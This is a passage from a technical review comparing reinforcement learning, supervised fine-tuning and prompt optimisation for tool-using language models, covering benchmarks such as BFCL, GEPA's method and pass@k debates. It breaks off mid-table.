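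| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 |
| RL without search | 0.224 | 0.271 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (IRCoT) | 0.181 | 0.239 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| One automatic search before answering (RAG) | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| RL with search, from the instruction-tuned model | 0.325 | 0.385 |
| RL with search, from the base model | 0.303 | 0.431 |

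The prompted models did worse when they ran their own searches than when the harness ran one search for them. This supports the claim that small prompted models handle the loop badly. After RL, the models that ran their own searches did best. The number of searches per question also grew during training.

Some of the gain does not come from reacting to search results. RL without search raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.09, perhaps partly because the model learned to give answers in the short form that exact matching requires. The paper's headline improvement of 41% compares a trained base model with an instruction-tuned one using RAG. When both sides of the comparison use the instruction-tuned model, the improvement is 27%.

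The results vary by dataset too. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining several facts, the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.320 when prompted with Search-o1. Training the same model using RL with search gave a score of 0.264, and training the base model this way gave 0.088.

Jin and colleagues obtained the scores in the table with PPO, an older RL method that compares each rollout with a second network's estimate of the expected reward. GRPO learned faster in their tests, but its reward collapsed after many steps. Its final scores were slightly higher than PPO's in three of the four comparisons, but much lower for the 7-billion-parameter base model (0.350 versus 0.431).

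The search engine in this experiment always returned three passages. They could be irrelevant, but the engine never timed out or changed its interface. The only explicit error message came from the harness, which added a note that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink if the model wrote neither a search nor an answer. The experiment therefore shows that RL improves how a model searches and uses what it finds, but not that RL teaches it to cope with unexpected failures.

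Qian and colleagues compared the original model with versions trained by SFT and GRPO. On BFCL, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.97% to 58.38%, while SFT on the same 4,000 examples lowered it to 36.53%. For Llama-3.2-3B, SFT and GRPO raised the score from 22.09% by almost the same amount, to 44.16% and 44.10%. The advantage of RL over SFT therefore depends on the starting model, and for Qwen2.5-7B some of it exists because SFT made the model worse.

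The multi-turn category of BFCL is the most relevant to feedback, because the model has to work over several exchanges. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.25% to 18.12% in this category, but the three smaller models stayed below 4%. When Liu and colleagues reran the ToolRL method on the 7-billion-parameter model, its multi-turn score was only 11.25%, although the overall score was nearly the same. Training on single steps seems to improve individual calls much more than long interactions, as its design would suggest. Finding out how these models behave when a tool returns an error requires separate tests.

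### Worked examples to start the training

If the starting model can't use a tool at all, every rollout fails and GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures. The usual solution is a round of SFT before RL. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, use a prompt instead. At the start of training, the prompt for every rollout contains three worked examples of a model reasoning, searching and answering. With these examples, the model produces some successful rollouts, and RL makes those rollouts more likely. The researchers then cut the examples to two and finally to none, and by the end of training the model searches without them.

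This method uses prompting to produce the first successes and RL to make them permanent. It needs only three examples, which Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write, whereas SFT commonly uses hundreds or thousands of transcripts. The reward is 0.8 for an exactly correct answer plus up to 0.2 for the correct format, with a small deduction if the model doesn't search.

On five sets of factual questions, the trained Qwen2.5 models averaged 40.16% at 3 billion parameters, 49.12% at 7 billion and 51.84% at 14 billion. Ye and colleagues compare the first two figures with 31.10% and 38.16% for Search-R1. Those Search-R1 scores are identical to the ones Jin and colleagues published, which relied on 2018 Wikipedia pages. Ye and colleagues describe using live Google results, so a better search engine could explain much of the difference.

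At 14 billion parameters, the only comparisons are with two prompts that don't use search, and the better one scored 31.16%. The results include no score for a model given the same three examples and search engine but no RL training, so they don't show how much RL improved on the prompt alone.

The method was also very sensitive to how the examples were removed. When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage between the stages with two examples and none, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA, one of the five sets, fell from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model had learned to stop early, and finished more than 80% of questions within two searches.

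In a test on competition mathematics with a code interpreter, Qwen3-8B scored 64.1% on the 2024 AIME problems and 51.7% on the 2025 problems. ReTool, which uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. Each year's set has 30 problems, so both differences are less than one problem.

Other researchers also found SFT unnecessary. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Zero*, trained base models directly with a reward that first encouraged exploration and later favoured patterns that worked. They report results more than 7% better than both SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. Qian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.38% on BFCL with GRPO alone, but only 39.25% when GRPO followed a short round of SFT. They suspect that SFT made the model memorise its examples.

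### What changes in the model's behaviour

A trained model can score higher because it reacts better to tool replies or because it makes better calls in the first place, so Yu and colleagues examined the behaviour itself. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating support tickets. They used SFT on 892 successful transcripts from a stronger model, then GRPO on 343 tasks with live tools.

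On ClawEval, a benchmark of such tasks, the model solved 14.3% of tasks in all three attempts before training, 21.7% after SFT and 31.7% after RL. On MCPAtlas, which tests a wider range of tools, RL raised the score from 21 of 89 tasks (23.6%) to 25 (28.1%).

Yu and colleagues then compared 100 rollouts from the model before RL with 100 from after. Calls to the shell, a general-purpose command line, fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all calls, and from 13.2% to 5.6% among successful rollouts. The model used tools made for the particular service instead. RL had changed which tool the model chose, which is a useful habit but not necessarily a reaction to feedback.

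In a second harness, Codex, the model more often read back what it had written to a service to check that the change had gone through. This is closer to acting on feedback, because the check could reveal a mistake. Error recovery also improved but remained the weakest of the five skills the researchers measured. They suggest it may need dedicated data or training methods.

Even that improvement is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues define error recovery as the share of rollouts with at least one failed command that still solve the task. In Codex, RL raised the model's overall success rate on ClawEval from 21.1% to 32.5%. A model that solves more tasks in general will also solve more of those in which a command failed, even if it responds to the failure no better than before.

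*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separated these effects for a model that can enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. RL mainly reduced the harm the tool did: the model made fewer mistakes on questions it could already answer without zooming in. RL did much less to help the model use the tool on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The researchers examined 370 questions that the model kept failing whether or not the tool was available. On 271 of them, it never called the tool.

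## The case that feedback can improve the prompt instead of the weights

In the flight example, the error message gives the new parameter name, but GRPO uses only the reward for the whole rollout. A language model that read the transcript could instead write down that `get_flight_status` now takes `departure_date`. With that line in the prompt, the next call would probably be right the first time, without any change to the weights.

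Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (July 2025) argue in *GEPA* that language often gives a model much more to learn from than a single reward does. A transcript contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the scoring program can often add a reason for a low score, such as a compiler error. Their method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), rewrites a system's prompts and leaves its weights unchanged. They report that it beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks, and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

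### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A system may contain several prompts, for example one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. GEPA starts with simple versions of these prompts, some training tasks and a separate set of validation tasks. It repeats the following steps until it uses up its rollout budget.

1. Choose a candidate, meaning one complete set of prompts, from a pool.
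2. Run the candidate on three training tasks and keep the transcripts. A feedback function gives each attempt a score and, where possible, a written explanation of the score.
3. Show a language model one of the prompts along with the transcripts, scores and explanations, and ask for a better version. The request tells the model to include facts specific to the task and any general strategy that worked.
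4. Run the revised candidate on the same three tasks, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, run it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

Always revising the best candidate tends to get the search stuck, so GEPA keeps a varied set of candidates. For each validation task, it records which candidates have the top score. It drops any candidate that another one dominates, then samples one of the rest to revise, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best. A candidate with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it alone answers certain questions, and later prompts can incorporate its lesson. On four of the tasks, this rule raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 points for always revising the best candidate.

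For example, GEPA rewrote a prompt in a system that answers questions with several searches. The original prompt for the second search was a single sentence asking for a query. GEPA's version instructed the model to look for what the first search had missed and not to rephrase the question. If the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. RL on a search engine might teach a similar habit, but a developer can read and correct the instructions in a prompt.

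### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. They ran GRPO for 500 steps of 48 rollouts each, or 24,000 rollouts in total. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The table gives test scores and GEPA's total budget.

| Task | Outside the model | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
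|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Wikipedia search | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | Wikipedia search | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | another language model | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (exact output instructions) | nothing | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | nothing | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
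| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | nothing | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

The average gap is 5.94 percentage points, and the largest is 19 points, on HotpotQA. GRPO did better on AIME.

The figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The whole search used 3,593, though, and a developer can't know which prompt is best until it ends. Over the whole search, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. But most of GEPA's rollouts went to validation, while GRPO's total of 24,000 counts only training. Counting only rollouts on training tasks, GEPA needed 79 to 737 to reach its best prompts.

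The two largest gains came on the tasks with a search tool, but the program for these tasks runs a fixed sequence of up to three searches, so they don't test long tool use. The model writes the queries but doesn't decide whether to search or when to stop, and nobody injected tool failures. The feedback function also listed the correct documents still missing after each search for the reflecting model, whereas GRPO received only a score. GEPA is designed to use such information, but providing it requires a dataset that lists the correct documents. In the flight example, the error message would serve the same purpose, but a plausible but false departure time would not.

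GRPO's one-point gain on HotpotQA is surprisingly small, given how much RL improved the Search-R1 models on similar questions. Agrawal and colleagues checked whether LoRA was the cause by training all the weights on a two-search version of HoVer, and found a similar gap.

Another GEPA experiment is closer to a loop with tool replies. GPT-4o wrote programs for an AMD processor and could revise each one up to ten times after reading compiler errors and speed measurements. Its programs used 4.25% of the processor's vector capacity on average, and a single prompt from GEPA raised this to 26.85%. However, the researchers scored the prompt on the same programs GEPA had used to develop it, and they did not compare GEPA with RL in this experiment.

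### Newer comparisons

In a later paper, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), however, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including Agrawal, write that changing the prompt alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. They gave Qwen3-8B two tasks: predicting the output of code (CodeIO) and a hard version of HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
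| GEPA only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| RL only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

The amount of RL training probably explains much of the disagreement with the original GEPA paper. The CodeIO scores for RL come from step 1,100, at 256 rollouts per step. That is about 282,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO had in the GEPA paper. Prompt revision seems to raise scores quickly and then level off, while RL raises them more slowly but ends up higher. The tasks and the RL algorithm also differ between the papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rollouts.

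Alternating GEPA with RL worked best. Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA after every six RL updates so that the prompts kept up with the changing weights. On both tasks, this matched the best score of RL alone with 51% fewer rollouts, counting GEPA's own. Optimising the prompt once and then training gave no lasting advantage, because RL eventually learned the same things.

Written feedback can also help when every rollout in a group fails and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on finding a path between two points in a graph, which the starting model almost never managed. With RL alone, reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. The alternating method began earning reward at around step 50, because the feedback showed where each proposed path went wrong and GEPA turned this into instructions.

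Which method looks more efficient also depends on what is counted. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) compares written skills with GRPO by the number of different tasks each has seen, on the grounds that counting rollouts or weight updates would favour GRPO. Counting tasks is sensible when they are scarce, but the number of rollouts matters more when every rollout calls a paid service.

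An independent test of GEPA had mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran it on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from writing answers in a form the scoring program could read. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. But the researchers had put ten paragraphs in the prompt, including the two with the answer, so the models had no search queries for GEPA to improve.

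They also point out that a prompt can look better by luck. If an optimiser tries k prompts on n validation tasks and none is truly better than the original, the best of them will still seem better by roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score from task to task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and σ = 0.181, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and it scored 0.8 points below the original on the test questions.

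### Keeping past attempts in the prompt

GEPA condenses many attempts into instructions, while other agents carry a record of their experience in the prompt. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent criticises its own decisions and keeps the criticism in a memory that guides its later behaviour. *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) describes Reflexion as effective on simulated household tasks and HotpotQA without fine-tuning.

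Their own method, PARL, appends every state, action and reward to the prompt, without any written criticism. The prompt therefore includes the reward, which normally only the training program receives. They had GPT-4o play 100 episodes of three simple games and then tested it on 100 more. For comparison, they trained small neural networks with PPO and other standard RL methods on 100,000 examples. The table gives average rewards.

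| Agent | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL with full history | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
| PARL with random rewards in its history | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| PARL without past episodes | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |

PARL's clearest success is Frozen Lake, where the player has to cross the ice without falling into a hole and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the other side. PARL succeeded in 66% of episodes with its full history and in none when the rewards were random, so GPT-4o must have used the rewards to choose its moves. PARL's lead over PPO in blackjack may be luck, because the difference of 0.16 is only slightly more than one standard error over 100 hands.

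No agent delivered a passenger in Taxi. PPO learned to avoid illegal pick-ups, which carry a ten-point penalty, but PARL did not, and it scored worse with its history than without. An episode of Taxi can last 100 actions, so 100 episodes can add 10,000 records to the prompt. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger suspect that long histories add noise, and suggest retrieving only the relevant episodes. PARL also learned much better when a script translated the game's numerical codes into sentences. Once PARL had found a path across the ice, it repeated that path without looking for a shorter one.

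### The same error in a different place

Changing the history can also alter how a model reacts to an error when the model has no earlier attempts to learn from. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the position of an error message affects what a model does next.

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios for six read-only tools, including one that looked up flights. They tested each scenario with three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it after a fixable error, and stop and tell the user after a permanent error, such as a missing permission. The researchers either left the error in the tool reply or removed the failed call and described it in a note at the end of the user's message. They also added or omitted one sentence of guidance, such as a statement that retrying should succeed. This made 720 conversations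 for each of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct next actions for two of them.

| Model and error | Tool reply | Tool reply with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixable | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
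| Llama-3.1-8B, fixable | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With the error in its usual place, Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary failure. When the error was in a note instead, it repeated the call every time, even without guidance. But it also stopped correctly after only 60% of permanent errors, down from 100%, a problem that guidance fixed. The note seems to have made the model more willing to call tools in general, not just better at telling errors apart.

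Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite and almost never stopped. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases when the researchers added "Do not call any tool again" to the note, but in 59 of 60 when they kept the failed call in the history and put the note in a new user message after it.

Woo and colleagues then tested this last arrangement on 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It outperformed deleting the failed call by an average of 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones, but nearly all of the gain came from two Llama models. They also inserted errors into real coding sessions, using one model from each size group. Compared with leaving the error in the tool reply, the new message raised the share of correct actions by 34.4 points for both models, but the better model still acted correctly in only 57.8% of cases.

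Finally, they built the method into the software that runs the model, which had to detect and classify errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The method produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks.

These results weaken the claim that a prompted model's reactions are fixed at its defaults. Qwen3-8B could already react correctly to a temporary failure, but the usual message format did not elicit that reaction. An experiment that compares RL with a prompted model in that format may therefore attribute to RL a behavior that a different format would have produced without training. But the guidance named the correct action, so the best scores measure how well a model follows advice rather than how well it diagnoses an error. Woo and colleagues also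 warn that repeating a payment on this advice could charge a customer twice, and that copying a tool's text into a user message gives more authority to any malicious instructions in it.

### Length, transfer and diagnosis

Critics of learning through prompts object that a lesson in the prompt, unlike one in the weights, takes up context on every later request. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes running GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved the prompt of a model that reviews tool calls. Scores on BFCL rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, but the prompt became about 4.5 times as long.

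Agrawal and colleagues reply that their prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that also adds worked examples. Running GEPA's search on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost them only $86, and *ROMA* (2026) presents a variant that needed 150 evaluations instead of the original's 560. Many developers also have no alternative to improving the prompt, because they can't change the weights of the strongest commercial models.

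Another objection is that the lessons may apply only to the system or tasks that produced them. The longer prompt for Terminal-Bench consisted of named lessons for individual tasks and appeared to contain details copied from the first set, which fits the finding that it hurt performance on later tasks. Prompts seem to transfer better between models. When Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3-8B with GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Still, a prompt can become fitted to particular weights. Tiwari and colleagues gave the model they had trained in alternation with GEPA a prompt optimised for the starting model, and its accuracy on HoVer-hard fell from 21.2% to 17.9%.

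The most serious objection is that a written lesson helps only if the model finds the real cause of the failure. GEPA may avoid part of the blind spot that Tsui measured, because it presents the transcript as something to review. But even with that framing, Tsui's models caught few of their natural errors, so GEPA still depends heavily on how clearly the feedback function explains the failure.

Tiwari and colleagues tested a method in which the model reads reflections on its own earlier attempts during RL, without help from an outside model. It scored 18.0% on HoVer-hard and 37.9% on CodeIO, below RL without reflections on both. But a small model can sometimes diagnose itself well enough to improve its prompts. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B do the tasks and revise its own prompts on five datasets. Showing it only its failures raised the average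 test score by 8.0 points. Showing it no examples worked best for improving individual prompts during the search, but the final prompts gained only 1.4 points.

Defenders of prompt revision have proposed better ways to diagnose failures. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) argue that reflecting on a few examples at a time can miss systematic errors. Their optimiser reads a report on failures that recur across the whole set of tasks, and keeps earlier reports in memory. *RLPE* (2026) uses RL to train an adviser, a model that reads another model's transcripts and writes a better prompt for it. This leaves the task model's weights unchanged, but the adviser needs the kind of training that prompt revision was supposed to replace.

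## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A higher score after RL can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Qwen3-8B, for example, could already respond correctly to temporary failures, but did so only when researchers moved the error message into a note. If RL had produced the same change, it would have made an existing ability more reliable.

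Reliability still matters in practice because a passenger asks about flight 482 only once. If a model corrects the rejected parameter in 2 out of 100 attempts before training and in 90 afterwards, RL has arguably added no ability, but it has made the model useful. The distinction between adding an ability and making it more reliable matters for the claim about prompting, because a better prompt might also bring out an ability the model already has.

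### Counting many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL changes the chance of solving each in a single attempt as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
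|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL nearly tripled the average score for one attempt. With 64 attempts, the starting model scores higher than the RL-trained model, because its 2% chance of solving problem B in one attempt becomes a 73% chance of solving it at least once.

Nobody knows p in a real experiment, so researchers run n attempts, count the c successes and estimate

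pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in 64 attempts, pass@8 comes to 8/64, or 12.5%. When k equals n, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did.

### The finding on reasoning without tools

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained copy when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another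 run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

Yue and colleagues found that a starting model solved nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that its RL-trained version solved. For two of these problems, they also found that the starting model could predict the trained model's solutions about as well as the likelier of its own. They concluded that RL makes correct solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score for every number of attempts k. On this evidence, SFT can add abilities that RL can't if the solutions come from a stronger model.

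A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the correct answers to the hardest questions that the starting model solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

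### Replies

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at high k but explain it differently. In a typical training run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If just one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 for that problem at almost 1. Further training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but makes the model favour a few familiar solutions, which hurts its performance on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

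The falling total included some gains. Early in training, some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, although more problems stopped being solvable. Chance accounts for part of these changes, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts almost half the time. Stronger evidence comes from training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which lifted pass@256 above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but this experiment gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which presumably let training discourage failed attempts even when none succeeded.

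Other researchers disagree about how long training should last. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a similar claim from the ProRL project, that after long training a model could solve some problems that extensive sampling from the starting model had not solved. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer training lowered pass@256, so training longer doesn't seem to be enough on its own to widen the range.

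Artificial tasks give a clearer test, because researchers can control what the model has already practised. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes shown as images. The starting model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts. After RL, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, which it had consistently failed before.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, or a four-number extension of it, from the training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce these solutions. The model could already write expressions of this form before RL, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them. Whether RL added an ability here depends on whether knowing when to use a method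 counts as part of the ability. For tools it surely does, because a model that can write a search query but doesn't know when to search can't use a search engine well.

### Adding the number of tool rounds

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might go further if models interacted with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this idea in April 2026 with a measure called PASS@(k,T). It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds of tool calls:

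PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k),

where c_T is the number of successes in n attempts under that limit. With T = 0 the model has no tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

The second number matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra rounds. Suppose a question asks for the nationality of a film's director. The model has to search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director. With a limit of one search, it can learn the name but can't look the person up. More attempts don't help, because each one starts with a fresh history and can't use the name an earlier attempt found.

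This argument assumes that the model can't guess the missing fact and that no single search returns the answer. Real questions are often easier. Zhai and colleagues tested 100 such "bridge" questions from HotpotQA, and the starting model solved 67 of them when allowed one search per attempt and 64 attempts per question. It solved only three without searching, so it wasn't simply recalling the answers. Each question came with only ten paragraphs to search, so a single search may often have returned the one with the answer. In other cases the model may have found the director's name by searching and remembered the nationality.

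### The experiment on dependent searches

All the models in the experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one copy with SFT and another with GRPO on the same 200 HotpotQA questions. Half were bridge questions, and half were comparison questions, which need two independent searches. The RL reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the models on 100 held-out problems of each type, plus 100 mathematics problems without a tool. Each model had 64 attempts per problem and, on the search questions, up to five rounds. The table gives the percentage solved.

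| Problems | Attempts | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 1 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Mathematics, no tool | 64 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 1 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Independent searches | 64 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Dependent searches | 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| Dependent searches | 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On dependent searches, the RL model scored slightly lower than the starting model with one attempt and four points higher with 64. In mathematics, by contrast, RL helped most with few attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do.

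The conclusion rests on very few problems. The RL model solved five bridge questions that the starting model didn't, and failed one that the starting model solved. If each of these six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur in 14 of 64 cases (exact sign test, p ≈ 0.22). The RL model did better than the SFT model on nine questions and worse on one (p ≈ 0.02), so its advantage over SFT is better supported than the claim of a new ability. The SFT model failed seven questions that the starting model solved and solved three that the starting model failed, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.34).

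The gain might also shrink if the measurement were repeated. When the researchers simulated new sets of 64 attempts from the observed success rates, RL gained five questions on average and lost 2.7, and the 95% intervals for gains (2 to 8) and losses (1 to 5) overlapped. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier in the same training run solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model.

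On comparison questions, RL gained five and lost one, the same result as on questions that require dependent searches. Pooling both types gives ten gains and two losses (p ≈ 0.04), which is better evidence that RL helped with searching in general. But the equal gains weaken the paper's argument that the expansion comes from having to chain one search to the next.

The comparison with SFT has its own weakness. The researchers built the SFT transcripts from templates, using HotpotQA's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer, so every search was for the exact title of a relevant paragraph and succeeded. SFT on a stronger model's real attempts, including failed searches, might have done better.

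The RL run was also unusual because the average success of single attempts fell on bridge questions, although GRPO with this reward is designed to raise it. In the Search-R1 experiments, RL raised single-attempt scores substantially. This run used only 200 training questions, so it may be weak evidence of what a well-tuned run would do.

### What "cannot solve" means

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) restates a theorem by Wu and colleagues that RL can never discover a correct solution if the starting model gives it a probability of exactly zero. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small. No solution is therefore strictly impossible under plain sampling, although some sampling settings do cut off the least likely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical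 number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct answer.

In the search experiment, "cannot solve" therefore means "did not solve in 64 attempts". If a model solves a question once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. If RL raises its success rate to 5%, that chance drops to 4%. A modest gain in reliability on a hard question can look like a new ability. Between 16 and 64 attempts, the starting model's score on bridge questions rose from 67.5% to 77% and the RL model's from 69% to 81%. Neither score had leveled off, so more attempts might have widened the gap or closed it.

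Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the result as "reweighting", meaning that RL shifts probability towards strategies the starting model already used occasionally. Yue and colleagues give a similar explanation. Much of the disagreement is about how rarely the starting model must succeed for frequent success after RL to count as a new ability.

### Using the retrieved text

Zhai and colleagues argue that RL improved how the model uses the text it retrieves and had little effect on which searches it chooses. They took 200 successful rollouts from the RL model and measured the starting model's perplexity on each part. Perplexity, which is higher for text the model assigns lower probability, was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning. The RL model also didn't need longer chains of searches, as both models levelled off at about two rounds.

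The perplexity gap is weak evidence by itself, because a query often repeats names from the question and would be easy to predict in any model's rollouts. A second test, in which each model answered questions using its own search results and the other model's, points slightly the other way. With the starting model's searches, the starting model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the RL model 11. With the RL model's searches, each answered 12 of 81 correctly. Differences of one or two questions are too small to show whether searching or answering improved.

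In all five newly solved questions, the starting model's first search found a useful paragraph, but the model then reworded the first question, wrote too narrow a query or picked out the wrong name. The RL model copied the right name and searched for it. As the paper argues, this is an improvement in using retrieved text, but it resulted in a better second search. Using results and writing queries are hard to separate when each query depends on the previous result. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), a study of models that search with images and text, reports that RL improved both.

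SFT had a much clearer effect on the searches than RL did. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of queries, the RL model 45.5 and the SFT model only 14.7. Trying fewer different searches may be one reason the SFT model solved the fewest bridge questions in 64 attempts, although it also had the lowest score with a single attempt.

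### Problems with no correct attempt

A calculator experiment by Xu and Wang (*Learning to Use Tools*, August 2026) fits the view that RL mostly improves reliability. They trained models on Countdown using several RL methods, including RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then tested the models on 1,024 new puzzles.

| Training | Calculator | pass@1 | pass@16 |
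|---|---|---|---|
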